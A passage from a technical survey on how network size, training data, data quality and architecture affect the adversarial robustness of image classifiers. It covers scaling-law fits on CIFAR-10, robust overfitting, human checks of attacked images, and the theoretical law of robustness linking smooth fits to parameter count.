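|---|---|
| None | 54.44% |
| Blurred images drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class | 55.37% |
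| BigGAN | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 60.73% |

Even the blurred images helped a little. Training on the million diffusion images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same result.

These experiments and those from 2020 together compare two network sizes on four training sets, with the same training method within each row.

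| Extra training images | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% | 2.7 points |
| Photographs | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.1 points |
| 1 million generated | 60.73% | 63.58% | 2.9 points |
| 100 million generated | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 points |

The gain from size barely depends on the data. The 100 million generated images raised each network's robust accuracy by about 9 points, three times as much as the extra parameters did. A ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters reached 58.50% with those images, higher than the 57.20% that a network 24 times as large had achieved without extra data.

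Larger networks perform better when trained on poor data. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated images generated by BigGAN as real data. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurred images and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on BigGAN images. The WideResNet-70-16 scored 17.4 points higher than the ResNet-18. The gap was much smaller when all the training images came from BigGAN.

Better generators raised scores further. *Better Diffusion Models* used a newer diffusion model and 50 million generated images to reach 70.69% on CIFAR-10 with the same WideResNet-70-16. On the harder CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 reached 38.83% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 42.67%, a somewhat larger gain from size, at 3.8 points. With only one million generated images and shorter training, the larger network scored 38.69%, no better than the smaller one with 50 million. Peng and colleagues later raised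 the CIFAR-10 record to 71.07% by changing the design of the WideResNet.

### A formula for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 to predict how far robustness could rise. Researchers who build language models use these formulas to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators or generator settings of different quality.

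They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an Inception network represents them. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. Their sets of generated images had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the loss L on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID, written F:

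$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\eta}.$$

The three terms have different roles. The first is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, which shrinks as D grows. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it. With the fitted constants, the formula is

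$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Doubling N multiplies the first term by 2^−0.24, or about 0.85, so each doubling removes only 15% of the loss that increasing N can still remove.

A second fit converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

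$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

For a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064 for size, 0.109 for data and 0.561 for the floor. They add up to 0.733, which gives an accuracy of 70.8%. For a WideResNet-28-10, the size term is 0.103 and the accuracy is 2.9 points lower. That difference agrees closely with the 2.7 to 3.1 points that Gowal and colleagues had measured between the same two designs.

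According to the formula, an infinitely large network would gain 4.8 points over the WideResNet-70-16, reaching 75.6%. Unlimited images of the same quality would add another 8.2 points, and perfect image quality another 6.1. Together these give a ceiling of 89.8%, with network size accounting for a quarter of the total gain.

### Dividing a budget between network and data

Larger networks and more images both take more computing time, so a fixed amount of computation forces a choice between them. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The figure is so much larger partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and partly because generating the attacks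 takes computation too.

The cost of the attacks is easy to count in forward passes, each of which is one run of an image through the network. An ordinary training step costs about three: one to get the answer and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the parameters. An adversarial step with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss costs about 27:

- 20 for the ten attack steps, each with one forward pass and one gradient for the image
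- 1 to get the clean output that the attack tries to change
- 2 to compute the loss on the clean and attacked images
- 4 for the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters

With N × D fixed, making the network 1% larger means using about 1% fewer images. The best split is the one where the loss removed by a slightly larger network equals the loss added by slightly fewer images:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

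For the WideResNet-70-16 above, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.025, so shifting some of the budget from size to data would lower the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the previous record network was too large for its training budget.

They tested this by training a WideResNet-82-8 with the same computing budget as the 70.69% network. It has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and was trained on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59%. So a smaller network can be more robust at a fixed budget, but a larger network is still better when it gets at least as much data.

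Solving the equation for different budgets C gives

$$N^{*}\propto C^{0.48}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{0.52},$$

so network size and data should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the budget, for example, the best network is about 9 times as large and sees about 11 times as many images. When the images are poor, more of the budget should go to size. A simpler fit for the worst image set gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data, which is consistent with Gowal's finding that capacity can partly make up for poor images.

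The loss isn't very sensitive to how computation is split between network size and training length. Halving the network and training it for longer would reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation, and the smaller network takes less computation to run afterwards. But the formula may overestimate how much small networks gain from long training. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images from the fit, because these networks stopped improving sooner than the formula predicted. Including them changed the constants little.

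The study's largest run was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them unique, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, 3.0 points above the earlier 70.69%. By the formula, the increase from 267 to 366 million parameters contributed only about 0.3 points, and the fivefold increase in training images contributed about 2.5.

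### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and it would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

The plateau near 90% is less certain than the slow rise towards it. It comes from the constant 0.48, the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite perfect data, and no training run came close to those conditions. A second formula, in which poor images stop helping sooner, gives a constant of 0.52, which converts in the same way to a ceiling of about 87%. The simplest of the paper's three approaches fits a power law to the lowest loss at each budget and includes no floor on the loss.

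The three approaches give different predictions well before the plateau. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the computation used for the best network, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for one set of high-quality images, which correspond to accuracies of roughly 88%, 80% and 79%. All the runs used WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so the constants might differ for another design or dataset.

### How people did on the attacked images

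If robust accuracy does level off near 90%, one explanation is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of the research group classified every altered image and then every original, marking their confidence each time as low or high. GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, also classified the altered images.

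On average, the three people got about 64% of the altered images right, a quarter less than on the originals. Assuming they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most participants made the same mistake. For example, one altered image of a horse looks to people like a different animal. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognize.

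Changes that look like faint noise can fool an ordinary network. Most such changes don't affect a robust network, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use. A budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that on a 32×32 picture, which undermines the assumption behind the budget, that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Excluding the images that break this assumption raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

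The human score of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The human score assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images, so their true score is probably lower. The score also depends on the network under attack. The plateau concerns a far more robust network than the one used here, and an attacker facing such a network might have to change the visible content of more images. The sample was also small, consisting of three colleagues who knew the dataset. Still, the test shows convincingly that 100% is the wrong target at this budget.

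### A more pessimistic extrapolation

A few months earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had made a simpler extrapolation in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks of four sizes, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16. They also varied the loss, activation function, training length, number of attack steps and whether the training data included a million generated images.

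They sorted the runs by the computation they had used, took the most robust network at each level and fitted

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

This law's predictions turned out to be too low. Debenedetti and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 59.92%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used roughly 34 times as much computation and scored 73.71%, while the law predicts about 62%. The main reason for the gap is that the law treats all computation alike, whether it goes into more attack steps, a larger network or more passes over the same data. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million generated images, while Bartoldson and colleagues had hundreds of millions of better ones. Debenedetti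 and colleagues also found that accuracy grew faster with computation when the training set included generated images.

They also trained a statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings. The most useful settings for prediction were whether the training data included generated images, which loss was used and how many parameters the network had. With generated images, size mattered more and the other choices mattered less.

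They tried to reproduce the WideResNet-70-16 result of Gowal and colleagues using the same 2021 recipe but, despite careful checks, fell 3.7 points short of the published 63.58%. This gap is larger than the usual gain from a sevenfold increase in size, so network sizes can be compared reliably only when the same group trains both networks in the same way.

The two extrapolations differ in where the curve ends. The power law has no plateau and would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. Under both, reaching human-level robustness by enlarging networks and training budgets with current methods would be extremely expensive, and better data would help more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise cites work on vision scaling laws as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution.

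*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies computation spent when a model answers, instead of during training. It reports that more of this computation can make vision-language models much more robust, provided their training lets them follow security instructions on attacked inputs. The experiments mostly used smaller models, so they don't show how the benefit changes with size.

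## When does a larger network fail to gain robustness?

Adversarially trained networks usually become a few points more robust as they grow, but the gain can vanish or reverse. This happens when researchers keep training settings that suited a smaller network, train for too long, or put the extra parameters in the wrong layers. Too little data limits robustness in networks of every size. In one simplified model, extra parameters reduce robustness.

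### Accuracy improves while stability worsens

Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), split the adversarial training objective into two terms. For each training image x with label y, the network minimizes

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta\in S}\big[L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\big].$$

The training objective is the loss on the clean image plus λ times the largest rise in loss an attacker can cause. With λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving only the adversarial loss, the objective Mądry's group used. With λ = 0.5, the objective is Goodfellow's even average of clean and adversarial loss. TRADES has the same two-part form.

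Robust accuracy similarly depends on two conditions. An image counts towards it only if the network classifies the image correctly and no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. Wu and colleagues call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. Stability does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a network that gives every image the same label has a stability of 100%.

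They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, at 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width, and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They repeated each run three times.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| Perturbation stability, λ = 6 | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
| Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
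| Best λ | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Perturbation stability, best λ | 71.92% | 72.00% | 72.04% |
| Robust accuracy, best λ | 48.01% | 55.61% | 56.43% |

The value λ = 6 comes from the original TRADES work, where it was tuned on a small network. At that setting, wider networks are more accurate but less stable, and doubling the width from 5 to 10 does not improve robustness.

The loss of stability is less worrying than it looks, because the narrow network's lead comes from wrong answers that no attack changes. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images with such answers, which is 21.5% at width 1 and 13.1% at width 10. Among correct answers, 62.7% stay correct under attack at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10.

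The reversal between widths 5 and 10 is also fragile. It is 0.27 points, less than the spread between repeated runs at width 10, and it appears only under PGD. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, FAB and Square Attack, the width-10 network was already 0.5 to 0.9 points ahead at λ = 6.

### The link to local Lipschitzness

Wu and colleagues explain the falling stability by how steeply the loss can rise near an image. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance anywhere within the budget, then

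$$\max_{\delta\in S}\big[L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\big]\leq \varepsilon K.$$

K is a local Lipschitz constant, so it applies only in the neighbourhood of one image. Its estimate is the largest gradient found during ten steps of PGD. Wider networks generally had larger estimated values of K throughout adversarial training.

They also proved that the gradient of a fully connected network with H layers of width m is at most of order √(mH) if the weights stay close to their random starting values. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the bound. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the measurements are better evidence.

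### Retuning the stability term

A larger λ compensates for the lower stability of wider networks at a fixed λ. When each width uses its best λ, going from width 5 to width 10 raises robust accuracy by 0.82 points instead of lowering it by 0.27, as it did at a fixed λ. All three networks are then stable on about 72% of images, so the wider ones have higher robust accuracy entirely because they classify more images correctly.

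The other experiments show the same pattern. With the loss from Mądry's group, the width-10 network's robust accuracy was 0.75 points lower than the width-5 network's at λ = 1, but 1.42 points higher when each used its best λ. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98%.

Searching for λ manually on a wide network takes a lot of computing time, so Wu and colleagues automated the search. They tune λ on a thin network and record the ratio between the two loss terms at the end of training. While training a wider network, they keep adjusting λ to maintain that ratio. At width 10, this gave a λ of 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%. It took 50 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 192 hours for the manual search. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 54.73%, while the standard TRADES network of the same design scores 53.08%.

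Too small a weight can also make a network look more robust under PGD than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), three CIFAR-100 networks trained with a weight of 1 averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD but only 4.8% under AutoAttack. With a weight of 6, the averages were 29.4% and 24.4%.

### Training for too long

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so people train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training makes networks much less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8%, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robust loss on the training images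 kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them and stopped training when it peaked. An 18-layer network trained this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of its best checkpoint. Weight decay, random masking of image patches and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust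 accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that TRADES had reported for the same network design and attack.

Rice and colleagues then varied the width of a WideResNet. At every width, the final checkpoint was much less robust than the best one, so extra parameters don't prevent robust overfitting. The best checkpoint still improved as the network widened. At the final checkpoint, robust error rose with width over part of the range before falling again, a pattern called double descent. A wider network could therefore be less robust than a narrower one at the end of training, even though it had been more robust earlier. On CIFAR-10, training to the end raises robust error by 8.2 points, while a sevenfold increase in size usually lowers it by only about three.

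Researchers are still studying what causes the decline. Wu and colleagues traced it mainly to falling stability, since clean accuracy holds up. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to wrong labels on adversarial examples and argues that it is the early part of a double descent over training time. Rice and colleagues had treated the decline and double descent as separate. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting, training can produce a network with both good clean accuracy and robust overfitting.

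The perturbation budget also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports severe robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and much milder overfitting at 2/255. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found that larger budgets also make the loss harder to minimize, because a tiny change in the parameters can greatly change the worst-case perturbation of an image, and with it the gradient. They got better results by varying the budget during training, starting with a small one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

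### Too few examples

Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small for the task, as Schmidt and colleagues had suspected of CIFAR-10. In their simplified problem, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a point in d dimensions drawn from a normal distribution around one of two opposite centres:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\,\sigma^{2}I),\qquad \|\theta^{*}\|_2=\sqrt{d},\qquad \sigma\leq c\,d^{1/4}.$$

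Here c is a small constant. A learner with a single example can set w = yx and label new points by the sign of w·x. This classifier is at least 99% accurate with high probability.

Suppose that d is 10,000, every coordinate of the centre θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. On a new point, the score w·x favours the correct label by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can shift the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute entries of w. Those entries are mostly noise and average about 4.1 in absolute value, so the shift is about 10,200, which is enough to cancel the average score. Averaging four examples instead of using one halves the noise in w and reduces the shift to about 5,400, so the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

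The noise grows with the dimension, so the number of examples needed, n, does too. For budgets that aren't tiny, Schmidt and colleagues proved that it lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \leq\ n\ \leq\ c_2\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}.$$

With fewer examples than the lower limit, any learner's robust accuracy is close to 50%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer, because the examples contain too little information about where the centres are.

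In the second problem, each class sits at one corner of a cube with coordinates +1 and −1, and noise flips some of the coordinates. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a non-linear classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example. On MNIST, replacing the first layer with fixed thresholds greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, although it also reduced the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values aren't concentrated near black and white, thresholds made no significant difference.

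Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. Even with the best network size for each subset, robust accuracy required far more images than clean accuracy did. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), more training images lowered both clean and robust error for an adversarially trained transformer on three image datasets.

A larger network may need less extra data, though. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studied an artificial task in which a model learns from examples in its input. The number of extra examples needed under attack grew with the square of the attack's size, as in Schmidt's formula, but the multiplier fell from about 1,195 to 675 as the model's capacity rose sixteenfold. On real images, Gowal's group found that a larger network was about three points more robust than a smaller one, with or without extra data. A shortage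 of data evidently makes both networks less robust but doesn't remove the larger one's lead.

### Where the parameters go

A network's shape also affects its robustness, even at a given parameter count. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than those with over 80 million, and the robustness of networks with about 20 million differed by up to 6 points. The standard design ranked 45th. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and half as many parameters as the standard design.

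Reducing width in the last stage worked even better. Cutting it from 10 to 4 times the basic width left 17 million parameters and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from about 52% to 55%. Removing the last stage altogether cost 2 points, so the network does need it. Huang and colleagues then scaled this improved shape up and down:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
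| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Size still helps within a fixed shape, but nearly all of the benefit comes early. The last fourfold increase adds 0.36 points.

The new shape was also more robust under AutoAttack, but by smaller margins. At about 67 million parameters, it beat the standard shape by 0.85 points with plain adversarial training and by 1.63 with TRADES. With 500,000 extra photographs, the lead shrank to 0.6 points. A DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, scored 50.34% with 7 million parameters, while the standard WideResNet scored 49.18% with 66 million.

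Huang and colleagues explain the result with Lipschitz constants. Their bound for a network with random weights is a product of one factor per layer. Each factor grows with the layer's width, and the product grows exponentially with depth. Measurements only partly matched this explanation. Narrowing the first stage made that stage smoother but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the last stage did make the whole network smoother, perhaps because that stage is closest to the output.

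*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks based on ResNet-50, whose four stages worked best with depths of 5, 8, 13 and 1. Depth did help in the experiments of Xie and Yuille and of Gowal's group, so neither result means that it is harmful in general. *GRAPE* (2026) says that capacity "is not a one-dimensional concept". Its method starts adversarial training with a small network and adds hidden units during training, aiming for a more compact robust network for the same amount of computation.

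### Width, depth and initialization in theory

Theorists have reached conflicting conclusions about how width and depth affect robustness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile them for ordinary rather than adversarial training. They studied how much a small random change to the input alters the output on average, not the worst case. Most of their theory covers "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values.

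For a network with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, the change in output per unit of input change is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^{3}m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^{3}}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

Widening a narrow network makes it less robust because the square root dominates. As the network gets wider, the exponential dominates instead, the first term vanishes, and width no longer affects robustness. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, followed this pattern, with robustness falling and then recovering as width increased. Von Berg's group found no initial drop in robustness once training times were equal, but their narrowest networks had 128 units per layer.

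The effect of depth depends on how the random weights are drawn. The formula above is for He initialization, which gives the weights a variance of 2/m, and depth makes that bound worse. LeCun initialization uses 1/m, which multiplies the bound by (√2/2)^(L−2), or one-sixteenth for ten layers. The apparent benefit of depth doesn't make a label any harder to flip at the start of training, because the logits shrink along with the changes in them. They shrink because units that replace negative numbers with zero discard about half the signal's energy at each layer, and LeCun initialization doesn't make up for the loss. Zhu and colleagues also warn that deep networks with this initialization are difficult to train.

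Their bound levels off as the width m increases, while the bound from Wu's group grows as √m. The two are consistent because a constant quantity can satisfy both.

### A model in which extra parameters do harm

The clearest theoretical case against size comes from Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. They calculated exactly how robust a simple adversarially trained model becomes as it grows. The task is to predict a number y from d normally distributed inputs, where

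$$y=\beta\cdot x+\xi,\qquad \|\beta\|_2=1,$$

and ξ is noise with variance τ². The model is a two-layer network with N hidden units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\sigma(w_\ell\cdot x).$$

The first-layer weights w are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N output weights θ. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero and then subtracts a constant. The attacker may change x by at most ε in ℓ2 distance. The number of units N, the number of training examples n and the input dimension d all grow in proportion.

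Without an attacker, the test error is lowest when N is far larger than n, as double descent predicts. With an attacker, extra units often hurt:

- At ε = 0.1 and low noise, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension, the error under attack rises with N over the whole range.
- At ε = 1, it climbs to a peak where N exceeds n and then falls, but it never drops below 1 + τ². A model that always answers zero does that well.

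Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

The second result is less serious than it sounds, because at ε = 1 an attacker can shift the output of even the true rule β·x by 1, the standard deviation of the signal, so the true rule does no better than answering zero. The result for ε = 0.1 is more relevant to small perturbations, but two assumptions make it hard to apply to image networks. The correct rule is linear, so extra hidden units have nothing useful to represent, and the first layer is fixed, so it can't learn robust features, which is how real networks might use extra width.

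The calculation also applies to the model that best fits the attacked training data, with no early stopping and almost no penalty on large weights. Robust overfitting is worst under these conditions. Hassani and Javanmard suggest that a robust model may do better if it doesn't fit its training data perfectly. Greater size does not harm real networks this consistently. The best checkpoints in Rice's experiments improved with width. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), the gap between training and test loss did not explode as networks trained against one-step attacks on 1,000 MNIST images became wider or deeper.

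### What to adjust along with size

- The weight on stability should rise with width. A value tuned on a small network is usually too low for a large one.
- The stopping point needs its own check at each size, using robust accuracy on held-out images.
- The training set should grow at about the same rate as the network, according to the scaling laws for CIFAR-10.
- In WideResNets and similar designs, most of the extra capacity should go into the earlier stages, with the last one kept narrow or shallow.

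## Must a robust network be large?

The experiments on network size can't show whether a small network with the right weights would be as robust as a large one. Theorists have approached this question through smoothness. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model needs roughly nd parameters to fit n noisy training examples smoothly, where d is the dimension of the data. Their theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and a model with that many parameters can still be fragile. Experiments on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, suggest that much of the benefit of size comes from making a robust network easier to find during training.

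### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The idea began with *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020), which measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded this constant for AlexNet. Suppose a network outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of the output determines its answer. If its Lipschitz constant is L, moving the output from 1 to 0 requires changing the input by an ℓ2 distance of at least 1/L. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness around every training example that the network fits.

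They conjectured that for most datasets of n points, any two-layer network with k hidden units that fits the data perfectly satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \geq\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

for some constant c. A smooth fit would then take about one hidden unit per data point, while a fit of any kind takes only about one unit for every d points. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, that is roughly 60,000 units compared with 77. Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture in special cases, such as when n is about equal to d.

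### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke extended the idea from two-layer networks to almost any model with adjustable parameters. They consider n training pairs drawn independently, each with an input x in d dimensions and a label y between −1 and 1. They make three main assumptions:

1. The model has p parameters, none of them extremely large, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.
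2. The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
3. The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the average label for every possible input would have a mean squared error of σ² > 0.

With high probability, every model f of this kind whose mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − η then satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

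$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The margin η is how far the model's training error falls below the noise level. A two-layer network with k hidden units has about kd parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/k), as in the conjecture.

If n = 60,000 and d = 50, then nd is 3 million. Ignoring the constants, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per example, has a Lipschitz constant of at least √50, or about 7.1. This bound halves each time the number of parameters quadruples, and at 3 million parameters it is 1. In the two-class example above, the bound limits the guarantee on the smaller model's answers to changes shorter than about 0.14, but allows a guarantee on the larger model's answers for changes of up to length 1.

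By the classical rule, solving n equations takes n unknowns, so 60,000 parameters should be enough to fit 60,000 labels. Fitting them smoothly takes d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

### Isoperimetry

Nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to its equator, as in the task with two concentric spheres. In 1,000 dimensions, a random point on the unit sphere has a first coordinate of only about 0.03 in size. On such a sphere, every smooth function behaves like this: it is nearly constant over almost all of the space. Isoperimetry is the general form of this property. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

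$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\geq t\big)\ \leq\ 2\,e^{-dt^{2}/(2cL^{2})}.$$

With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 1, the chance that f differs from its average by 0.2 or more is at most 4 in a billion. With L = 10, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the condition gives no limit. Von Berg and colleagues note that L must be below about √(d/c) for isoperimetry to give a stronger limit than the boundedness of f alone.

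High-dimensional normal distributions satisfy isoperimetry, as do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. Photographs aren't distributed in any of these ways. Partly for this reason, Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of such distributions, so the data can form many separate clusters. Their law also holds for data on some curved surfaces of lower dimension, with the dimension of the surface in place of d. They hope that for real images, d can be an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. This number is much smaller than the number of pixel values.

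### The proof

The argument is simplest when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model must match them exactly.

1. **One function, one input.** Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its average value is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the chance that f(x) = 1 for a random input x is at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)).
2. **One function, all inputs.** About half of the n labels are +1, and f must equal 1 at every one of those inputs. The inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Without the constants, the chance that f fits everything is about e^(−nd/L²).
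3. **Many functions.** A model can choose among many functions after seeing the data. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most the sum of their separate chances, N e^(−nd/L²) = e^(log N − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N).
4. **From functions to parameters.** A model with continuous parameters contains infinitely many functions, so the proof places a fine grid over the parameters. If each parameter can take K values, the grid has N = K^p functions, and log N is p log K. The first assumption makes every other function in the class nearly equal to one on the grid. Substituting p log K for log N gives the law, with log K as one of the logarithmic factors.

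The full theorem also covers imperfect fits. Each label can be written as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and z is the noise. A model can have training error below σ² only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the training set. Bubeck and Sellke show that if the error is below σ² by η, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ must be at least η/4. Isoperimetry makes this correlation as unlikely for a fixed smooth function as an exact fit would be.

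The constants in these steps matter. With n = 60,000, d = 50, c = 1 and L = 1, the chance in the first step is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and roughly 10^(−317,000) over 30,000 inputs. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the union bound rules out a fit until the model has about 106,000 parameters, nearly 30 times fewer than nd. So nd describes how the required size grows with the data but isn't an exact threshold.

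The limit on parameter size is also necessary. A single real number can encode an unlimited amount of information in its digits, so one huge or extremely precise parameter could select any function from a long list. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that violates the law, although its non-linearity is highly artificial.

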